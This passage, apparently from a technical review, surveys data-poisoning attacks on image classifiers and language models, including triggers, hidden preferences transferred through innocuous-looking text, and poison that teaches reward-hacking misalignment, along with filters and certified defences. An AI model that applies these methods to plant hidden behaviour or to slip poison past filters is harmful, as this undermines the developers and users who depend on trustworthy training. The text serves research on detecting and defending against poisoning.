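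The bird-name effect was much weaker in open models than in GPT-4.1, the OpenAI model in the original experiment. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues strengthened it by adding clean data. Each poisoned example answered a user called Michael with an outdated bird name, while the clean examples answered James or Alice with names still in use. After training on 600 poisoned examples alone, Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, wrote like a 19th-century person in 8.1% of its answers to Michael. Adding 20,000 clean examples raised this to 71.9%, while its answers to other users rarely changed.

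Clarke and colleagues explain this with a regression model. When every poisoned example includes both the bird task and the name Michael, either could predict the old-fashioned style, and training tends to link the style to the task. The clean examples show the same task without the style, which leaves the name as the explanation.

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how this works. Let a be the amount of the trait that the model links to the task, and b the amount it links to the name. With 100 poisoned examples and n clean ones, suppose training minimises

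$$100\,(1-a-b)^2+n\,a^2+(a^2+9b^2).$$

The first term penalizes anything less than the full trait when both task and name are present, and the second penalizes any trait when only the task is present. The last term makes links to the name harder to learn than links to the task. Test questions contain the name but not the task, so the trait appears with strength b. The value of b is 0.10 without clean examples, 0.85 with 100 and 0.91 with 1,000.

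The clean data must resemble the poison but lack its trigger and trait, since unrelated instructions did not produce the effect. The effect also requires enough poison. When Clarke and colleagues used 100 poisoned bird names instead of 600, another model showed the 19th-century style in only 7.7% of answers. The effect also appeared with images of digits, although those poisoned images had false labels.

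The same approach could produce harmful behaviour. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on answers that exploit a flawed grading rule, paired with a prompt that openly asks the model to exploit it. After training on these examples alone, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time under that prompt, about as often as before training. When 80% of the training examples were clean, the rate under that prompt rose to 15.7%, but it did not rise under an ordinary prompt.

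### Preferences hidden in unrelated answers

A poisoned answer can teach a behaviour to which it has no visible connection. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a teacher model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. A student model trained on these lists also came to prefer owls. The numbers contained no reference to owls, and any list in the requested format was a valid answer.

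The effect occurred only when teacher and student came from the same base model. When the study appeared in *Nature* in 2026, Nature Asia reported that the researchers cautioned that the mechanism is unclear and that the traits they tested, such as favourite animals and trees, are simple. Researchers also dispute how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters. This explanation is hard to check in OpenAI's models, where the effect appears reliably, because the company does not publish the details of its fine-tuning.

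In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) looked for an attack that would work on other base models. They replaced the number lists with Alpaca, a standard set of 52,000 general instructions. They told the teacher to answer briefly and gave it a hidden instruction to love a particular subject: Catholicism, Stalin, Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom. They then removed every answer that mentioned the subject or in which another language model detected a favourable attitude to it.

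The remaining answers looked short and ordinary, but students from other model families still picked up the preference. Draganov and colleagues measured it with 50 versions of a request to name a favourite. After training on answers from Google's Gemma 3, Qwen3-14B named Reagan 96% of the time, Llama 3.1 8B 74% and Gemma 4 only 6%. Models trained on clean answers never named him. The preference persisted even when the researchers had another model rewrite every answer.

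Success varied with the subject, the models and the kind of question. GPT-4.1 could not produce an effective pro-Stalin dataset, perhaps because it would not adopt the attitude. When all 5,000 training examples were poisoned, over 50% of answers to open-ended requests showed a preference for Catholicism, compared with less than 20% of answers to moderately open ones. An open-ended question gives the teacher more acceptable answers to choose from, so the teacher's preference can influence the wording more.

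This attack also needs far more poison than the gibberish trigger. Most of the experiments used entirely poisoned datasets. In mixtures, success depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number. A set with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as one with 4,000 and 6,000. This is consistent with the findings of Souly and colleagues because these mixtures had no trigger, so the clean answers responded to the same kinds of request as the poisoned ones and pulled the model back towards neutrality. Draganov and colleagues also made versions in which a password activates the preference.

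### Attacking one task or topic

An attacker can target users by the task they ask the model to do. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) tested attacks on a single task, such as writing a poem from a title. The attacker wants every poem to mention a chosen item, such as Guatemala or the year 1997, while answers to other requests stay normal. The user's request contains no special phrase to trigger the attack.

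Sun and colleagues fine-tuned 12 open models on 1,000 clean examples and ten poisoned ones. They varied the kind of item the attacker wanted in the answers, how often it appeared in each answer, and whether it was one fixed item or any member of a category, such as any country in Central America. The success rate for poems of about 500 words averaged 38.8% across all models and variants, but 11 models exceeded 70% in their own most vulnerable variant. The chosen item appeared in only 0.47% of answers to other tasks, and scores on three standard tests changed by about one percentage point.

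The design of the poison mattered more than the size of the model. Mentioning the item five times instead of once in each poisoned answer roughly doubled the success rate. When the item was a year, teaching the model the whole category worked better than repeating one year, but when it was a person's name, repeating a single name worked much better. The success rate fell by about two-thirds when the answers grew from 100 words to 1,000.

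Three features of the experiment helped the attacker. The clean examples came from 20 other tasks, so the ten poisoned poems were the model's only fine-tuning examples of poem writing. If the victim also trained on clean poems, the attacker would have to outweigh them, as in the subpopulation attacks. The researchers also wrote fixed items in capital letters in the poisoned answers, which an attentive reader would notice. Finally, the models went through the data six times, so the ten examples could influence training repeatedly.

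An attack can also target inputs that share a topic. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) showed that poisoned training data can make a safety filter block harmless questions about one subject area.

### Where "clean label" stops being well defined

A photograph of a stop sign has one correct label, so an honest labeller reaches the same result by accepting the attacker's label or by choosing one independently. The results can differ for open-ended text. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023) concerns open-ended question answering, where there is no single true label to compare with the attacker's answer.

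The number lists are an extreme case. A request for ten whole numbers from 0 to 999 has 1000¹⁰, or 10³⁰, valid answers. A careful reader would accept the list from the owl-loving teacher, but an honest writer would almost certainly produce a different one. The attacker can choose any acceptable answer as the label, so calling this a clean-label attack would hide how much control the attacker has.

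It therefore helps to ask of each attack whether a careful reader would accept the poisoned answer and whether an honest writer would have given the same one. The table gives judgements for typical examples from the experiments.

| Poisoned answer | Would a reader accept it? | Would an honest writer give it? |
|---|---|---|
| "Positive" for a hostile review (Wan and colleagues) | No | No |
| "Positive" for a lukewarm review (Wan and colleagues) | Probably | Probably |
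| Random tokens after a trigger (Souly and colleagues) | No | No |
| A poem that mentions Guatemala (Sun and colleagues) | Usually | Rarely |
| An outdated bird name (Betley and colleagues) | Perhaps | Rarely |
| A list of numbers from a biased teacher (Cloud and colleagues) | Yes | Almost never |
| The correct option beside an annotation (Jia and Wu) | Yes | Yes |

Only the lukewarm reviews and the annotated questions meet the stricter condition. These two attacks would still work if the developers replaced the attacker's answers with someone else's, provided the new labeller read the lukewarm reviews the same way. The number lists would lose their effect because someone else would choose the numbers. NIST defines a clean-label attack as one in which the attacker does not control the labels, so the number lists do not qualify, even though every answer is valid.

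Tan, Huang and Li (2025) found in *The 'Sure' Trap* that poisoned answers with no harmful content can still teach a model to behave harmfully. They call these answers "benign-label" to distinguish them from clean-label ones, since a harmless answer is not necessarily correct.

Judging answers one at a time also misses what they have in common. A labeller who sees one outdated bird name may take it for an old-fashioned choice, but hundreds of such names form a pattern. In preference training, honest annotators may disagree about which of two good responses is better, so a dishonest annotator could favour one political view in every close comparison without making a choice that a reviewer could call wrong.

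## How far checks on labels protect a training set

A reviewer can only correct a label that is wrong. Suppose an attacker adds 500 images of stop signs with a sticker, falsely labelled "speed limit", and the developers pay people to label 80% of the training set again. The checkers should find about 400 of the false labels. If they delete those images, 100 remain, which is more than the roughly 75 falsely labelled images Turner and colleagues needed to plant a trigger in CIFAR-10. If they change the labels to "stop", the 400 corrected images work against the trigger, much as cover examples do, because they pair the sticker with the correct label. The second labeller also has to be independent of the first, since scanning a file again with the same antivirus engines, for example, would probably repeat the same mistake.

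Attackers design clean-label poison to survive relabelling, so it passes this check by definition. Inspectors could still look for signs of alteration in the images. However, Han and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which 48 professional annotators inspected examples from 16 attacks. When the attack altered the input but not the label, the annotators missed over 86% of the poison, which was close to guessing.

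### Two groups under one label

In 2018, researchers proposed two filters that look for a hidden subgroup among examples with the same label. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, train a network on the suspect data and take the features of each class from a late layer. They then find the direction v in which those features vary most, and give example i the score

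$$s_i=\big((f(x_i)-\bar f)\cdot v\big)^2,$$

where $\bar f$ is the average of the class. Airplanes with a trigger and the label "bird" lie apart from the real birds and stretch the class towards themselves, so they get high scores. The defender deletes the highest scores in every class and retrains. On CIFAR-10, 250 falsely labelled images planted a trigger that worked about 90% of the time. After the filter, the trigger caused hardly more errors than it did in a clean network.

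The defender has to guess an upper limit on the number of poisoned examples, and the filter deletes one and a half times that number from each class. With a limit of 250, it deletes 375 images per class and 3,750 in total, or 7.5% of the dataset. Tran and colleagues prove that the method can separate poisoned from clean examples if the squared distance between the two groups' averages is at least $6\sigma^2/\varepsilon$, where ε is the poisoned share of the class and σ² is an upper bound on either group's variance in any direction. For this guarantee to hold, the averages must be at least 11σ apart at 5% poison, and 39σ apart at 0.4%, the share in the 20-image checkerboard attack. The filter may still work at smaller distances.

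The second method, from *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018), splits each class into two clusters by its last-layer features. The algorithm always returns two clusters, even when the class contains no poison, so the defender has to judge whether either one is poisoned. The defender can treat an unusually small cluster as poison, or retrain without a cluster and see how the new model classifies it. If the new model classifies most of the "speed limit" images in the cluster as stop signs, the labels were probably false. A correctly labelled frog with a faint trigger would tend to pass this second test, because a clean model also classifies it as a frog.

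Both groups tested their filters on attacks that used ordinary triggers and false labels and were not designed to evade the filters. Saha and colleagues later tried spectral signatures on their hidden-trigger poison and specified which class to search. The filter flagged 135 of the 900 images in that class, 100 of which were poisoned, but for most pairs of classes it caught none of the poison. Picking 135 images at random would have caught about 15 poisoned ones. Subtle triggers can be hard to detect even when the labels are false. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that clustering separates the poison poorly when the trigger is a single pixel on a CIFAR-10 image. Neither filter was very effective against the subpopulation attacks of 2020.

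Researchers still usually test defenses against attacks that use false labels. For example, *HalluProbe* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026) detects triggers in models that describe images and reports over 90% accuracy, but it concentrates on attacks that change labels and covers clean-label attacks only in an appendix.

### Comparing a label with its neighbours

*Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (Peri, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) describes a filter that uses labels to detect poison even when the poison is correctly labelled. For each training example, the filter finds the k nearest other examples in feature space and deletes the example if its label is not the most common among them. If an attacker alters a frog image so that it sits near an airplane in feature space, the label "frog" is still correct, but most of the image's neighbours are labelled "airplane", so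 the filter deletes it. The attacker cannot easily avoid this, because the attack works by placing the frog near the airplane.

In the earlier example on a line, the clean A examples were at 4.6, 5.3 and 5.5, and the attacker's two B pictures were at 4.9 and 5.1. With k = 4, each poison has three A neighbours and one B, so the filter deletes it. Each A example has two A neighbours and two B, and the filter keeps it because its own label is tied for most common. With k = 3, each of the five examples has two neighbours with the other label, so the filter deletes them all.

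If the attacker uses n poisons, any k above 2n prevents them from forming a majority among each other's k nearest neighbours. The defender does not know n, so Peri and colleagues recommend setting k to between one and two times the number of examples per class. Their filter caught 799 of 800 feature-collision poisons and deleted 0.6% of the clean images. Against the convex polytope attack, it caught all 510 poisons and deleted 4.3% of the clean images. Every attack failed after filtering. A simpler filter that deletes the images farthest from the centre of their class caught only 395 of the 800 feature-collision poisons.

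Peri and colleagues did not test the filter against an attacker who knew about it, and they called for such tests. Aghakhani and colleagues found that most poisons passed the filter when the fine-tuning set held more poisons than images of the target's true class, because the poisons' neighbours were mainly other poisons. Peri and colleagues had suggested copying the images of small classes until all classes are the same size. This helps when the class is small but does not limit how much poison an attacker can add. The filter is also weaker when the target belongs to none of the classes in the training set.

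Gradient matching does not require the poison to lie near the target in feature space. In *Have You Poisoned My Data?*, De Gaspari, Hitaj and Mancini (2024) therefore compare each image with the average of every class at many depths of the network, and delete it if the closest class differs from its label. They report that most of the poisons their filter misses do not affect the trained model. They assume the attacker knows the training data and the feature extractor, but do not describe an attacker who designs poison to pass the filter.

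### Many models and a vote

A defence that ignores whether labels are right avoids this weakness. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) uses the same kind of vote as Blum and colleagues, with a separate neural network trained on each part of the data. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part using only the example itself, for instance the sum of its pixel values. An added example therefore enters only one part and changes only one model.

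Suppose 600 models vote "stop" and 300 vote "speed limit". At worst, one added example moves one vote from "stop" to "speed limit", which narrows the gap by two. After 149 added examples, the vote is still at least 451 to 449. The 150th could produce a tie, which goes to the class with the lower number. In general, if class c wins with $n_c$ votes, the number of added examples that cannot change the answer is

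$$\rho=\left\lfloor\frac{n_c-\max_{c'\neq c}\big(n_{c'}+\mathbf 1[c'<c]\big)}{2}\right\rfloor ,$$

where the brackets mean rounding down and the term $\mathbf 1[c'<c]$ is 1 when the rival class would win a tie. Here ρ is 149 or 150, depending on how the classes are numbered.

The certificate holds whatever labels the added examples carry. It also holds against an attacker who knows the whole method and can choose which part each example enters, so no separate test against an informed attacker is necessary. Deleting an example counts the same as adding one, but altering an example counts as a deletion plus an addition, so a certificate of 149 covers only 74 altered examples. The certificate also applies to data that may already be poisoned. If the vote is 600 to 300, the developer knows that removing any 149 examples would not change the answer.

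*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the certificate also covers trigger attacks if the trigger alone does not fool models trained on clean data.

The drawback is that each model is trained on only a small part of the data. The last column shows how many examples an attacker can add or delete with half of the test images still certain to get the right answer.

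| Dataset | Models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| German traffic signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| German traffic signs | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |

Protection against nine poisoned examples lowers accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 25 percentage points from the roughly 95% that an ordinary network achieves. Twenty poisoned images were enough to plant the checkerboard trigger. Using more models does not always improve protection, because 250 weak models agree less often than 50 better ones.

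Protection is much easier when the attacker can change only labels. For this case, Levine and Feizi let every model learn features from all the inputs without their labels, then give each model the labels for only its own part of the training set. With 1,000 models, the vote was right on 89% of CIFAR-10 images, and the prediction for the median image was guaranteed to withstand 392 changed labels. The label-only attack FLIP began to plant triggers with a similar number of changed labels, but Levine and Feizi measured their guarantees on images without triggers.

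Later work has improved the certificates without removing the trade-off. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) uses each example to train several models, chosen by a fixed pattern. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes a limit on how much poison any defence can tolerate. If the conjecture is true, partition voting comes within a constant factor of that limit, provided its models learn from as few examples as possible. Better certificates would then have to come mainly from models that can learn from fewer examples.

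Certificates look unpromising for language models, because the number of poisoned documents they cover can never exceed half the number of models trained. Certifying against the 250 documents used in the experiments of Souly and colleagues would take at least 500 models, each trained on only about 520 million of the 260 billion tokens used for the largest model in those experiments.

### Rewriting the training text

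Halloran and Bhatt (2026), in *Be Kind, Rewrite*, try to remove the poison from the text itself by having a second language model rewrite every training sample before fine-tuning. They tell this model that an attacker has put harmful content in the text, and give it three similar, harmless samples from a trusted collection as a guide.

The tests of rewriting used four open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and five kinds of trigger, such as the phrase "Current year: 2024". The attacks taught the models to answer harmful requests when the trigger was present. Rewriting reduced the average success rate from 74.6% to 30.7%, with rates after rewriting ranging from 16.5% for Qwen2.5-7B to 44.6% for Llama 3.1 8B. A plain request to paraphrase, with no warning and no examples, reduced the average to 41.0%, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from breaking up the trigger phrases.

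Rewriting also reduced the harm from poison without triggers. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 2.1% of harmful requests before the attack, 72.0% after it and 33.4% when the researchers rewrote the data first. Plain paraphrasing did not help this model. Rewriting increased the total running time by 38.5% in one test and did not lower average scores on seven standard benchmarks.

Halloran and Bhatt also prove that harmless examples make a harmless rewrite more likely, but their proof does not establish by how much. They did not test an attacker who knew the developers would rewrite the data. Such an attacker could avoid fixed phrases and use poison that survives rewording, as the hidden preferences in *Phantom Transfer* did.

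### Finding poison with confirmed examples

The most recent of these defences, SAGE, starts from a few examples that an expert has already judged. On CIFAR-10, Han and colleagues used 22 of them: two clean images from each of the ten classes and two confirmed poisons. They trained a feature extractor on a separate dataset, CIFAR-100, and used it to measure how similar each remaining image is to the 22. If $g_j$ is 1 for a confirmed poison and 0 for a clean image, the score of image i is

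$$\hat g_i=\frac{\sum_j e^{\tau\,\mathrm{sim}(i,j)}\,g_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau\,\mathrm{sim}(i,j)}},$$

and SAGE deletes the image if the score is at least 0.5. The similarity runs from −1 to 1, and τ controls how much the closest examples count. Because there are ten times as many clean examples as poisons, an image that is equally similar to all 20 clean ones must be noticeably more similar to the two poisons before SAGE deletes it. With τ = 13, one of the values in the paper, the difference has to be about 0.18. The class label of the image plays no part in the score.

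Han and colleagues tested seven clean-label attacks, three of which (feature collision, Bullseye Polytope and gradient matching) targeted single inputs. The defense SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 poisons on average and held the attacks' success rate to 5% or less, at most one success in 20 trials. It deleted 1.5–2% of the training set, and between a third and a half of the deleted images were clean.

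The gradient-matching results may overstate how much protection SAGE provides. For comparison, Han and colleagues also ran the neighbour filter of Peri and colleagues. It deleted only about 205 images, 19 of them poisons, yet the attack's success rate fell from 75% to 10% and accuracy fell from 94.9% to 89.7%. Deleting so few images can hardly explain such a drop in accuracy. Han and colleagues may have trained the defended networks differently from the undefended ones, in which case some of the protection credited to SAGE may also come from the training.

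SAGE was less effective against the four trigger attacks: Narcissus and three versions of *Wicked Oddities*, which selects the most useful images to poison.

| Attack | No defence | Activation clustering | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91.2% | 4.3% | 13.1% |
| *Wicked Oddities*, patch | 89.7% | 89.2% | 27.2% |
| *Wicked Oddities*, blended pattern | 93.8% | 93.8% | 46.2% |
| *Wicked Oddities*, faint stripes | 93.7% | 93.8% | 34.0% |

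Activation clustering worked better than SAGE against Narcissus, but it lowered accuracy by five points and was ineffective against the other three attacks. Another filter, FLARE, reduced the success rates of all four attacks to about 10% or less, but the resulting networks classified only 46–55% of clean images correctly.

SAGE needs only a few examples known to be poisoned or clean, but the poisoned ones are hard to find. When 1% of the images are poisoned, a random sample of 200 contains two poisons on average. Inspectors who recognise fewer than 14% of poisons, as in the study of professional annotators, would have to look at more than 1,400 images to find two, and would also raise many false alarms. Han and colleagues expect confirmed poisons to come from forensic work, for instance after an incident. When the researchers drew the clean examples at random instead of taking two from each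 class, SAGE deleted roughly 1,500 to 2,200 clean images. They did not test what happens if the expert wrongly marks a poison as clean.

The researchers also did not test an attacker who knew about SAGE, though they describe what one might try. The attacker would not know which examples the expert will confirm, but could make the poisons differ more from one another, so that two confirmed ones reveal little about the rest. This would probably weaken each poison's effect on the model, and nobody has yet measured how effective the attack would remain.
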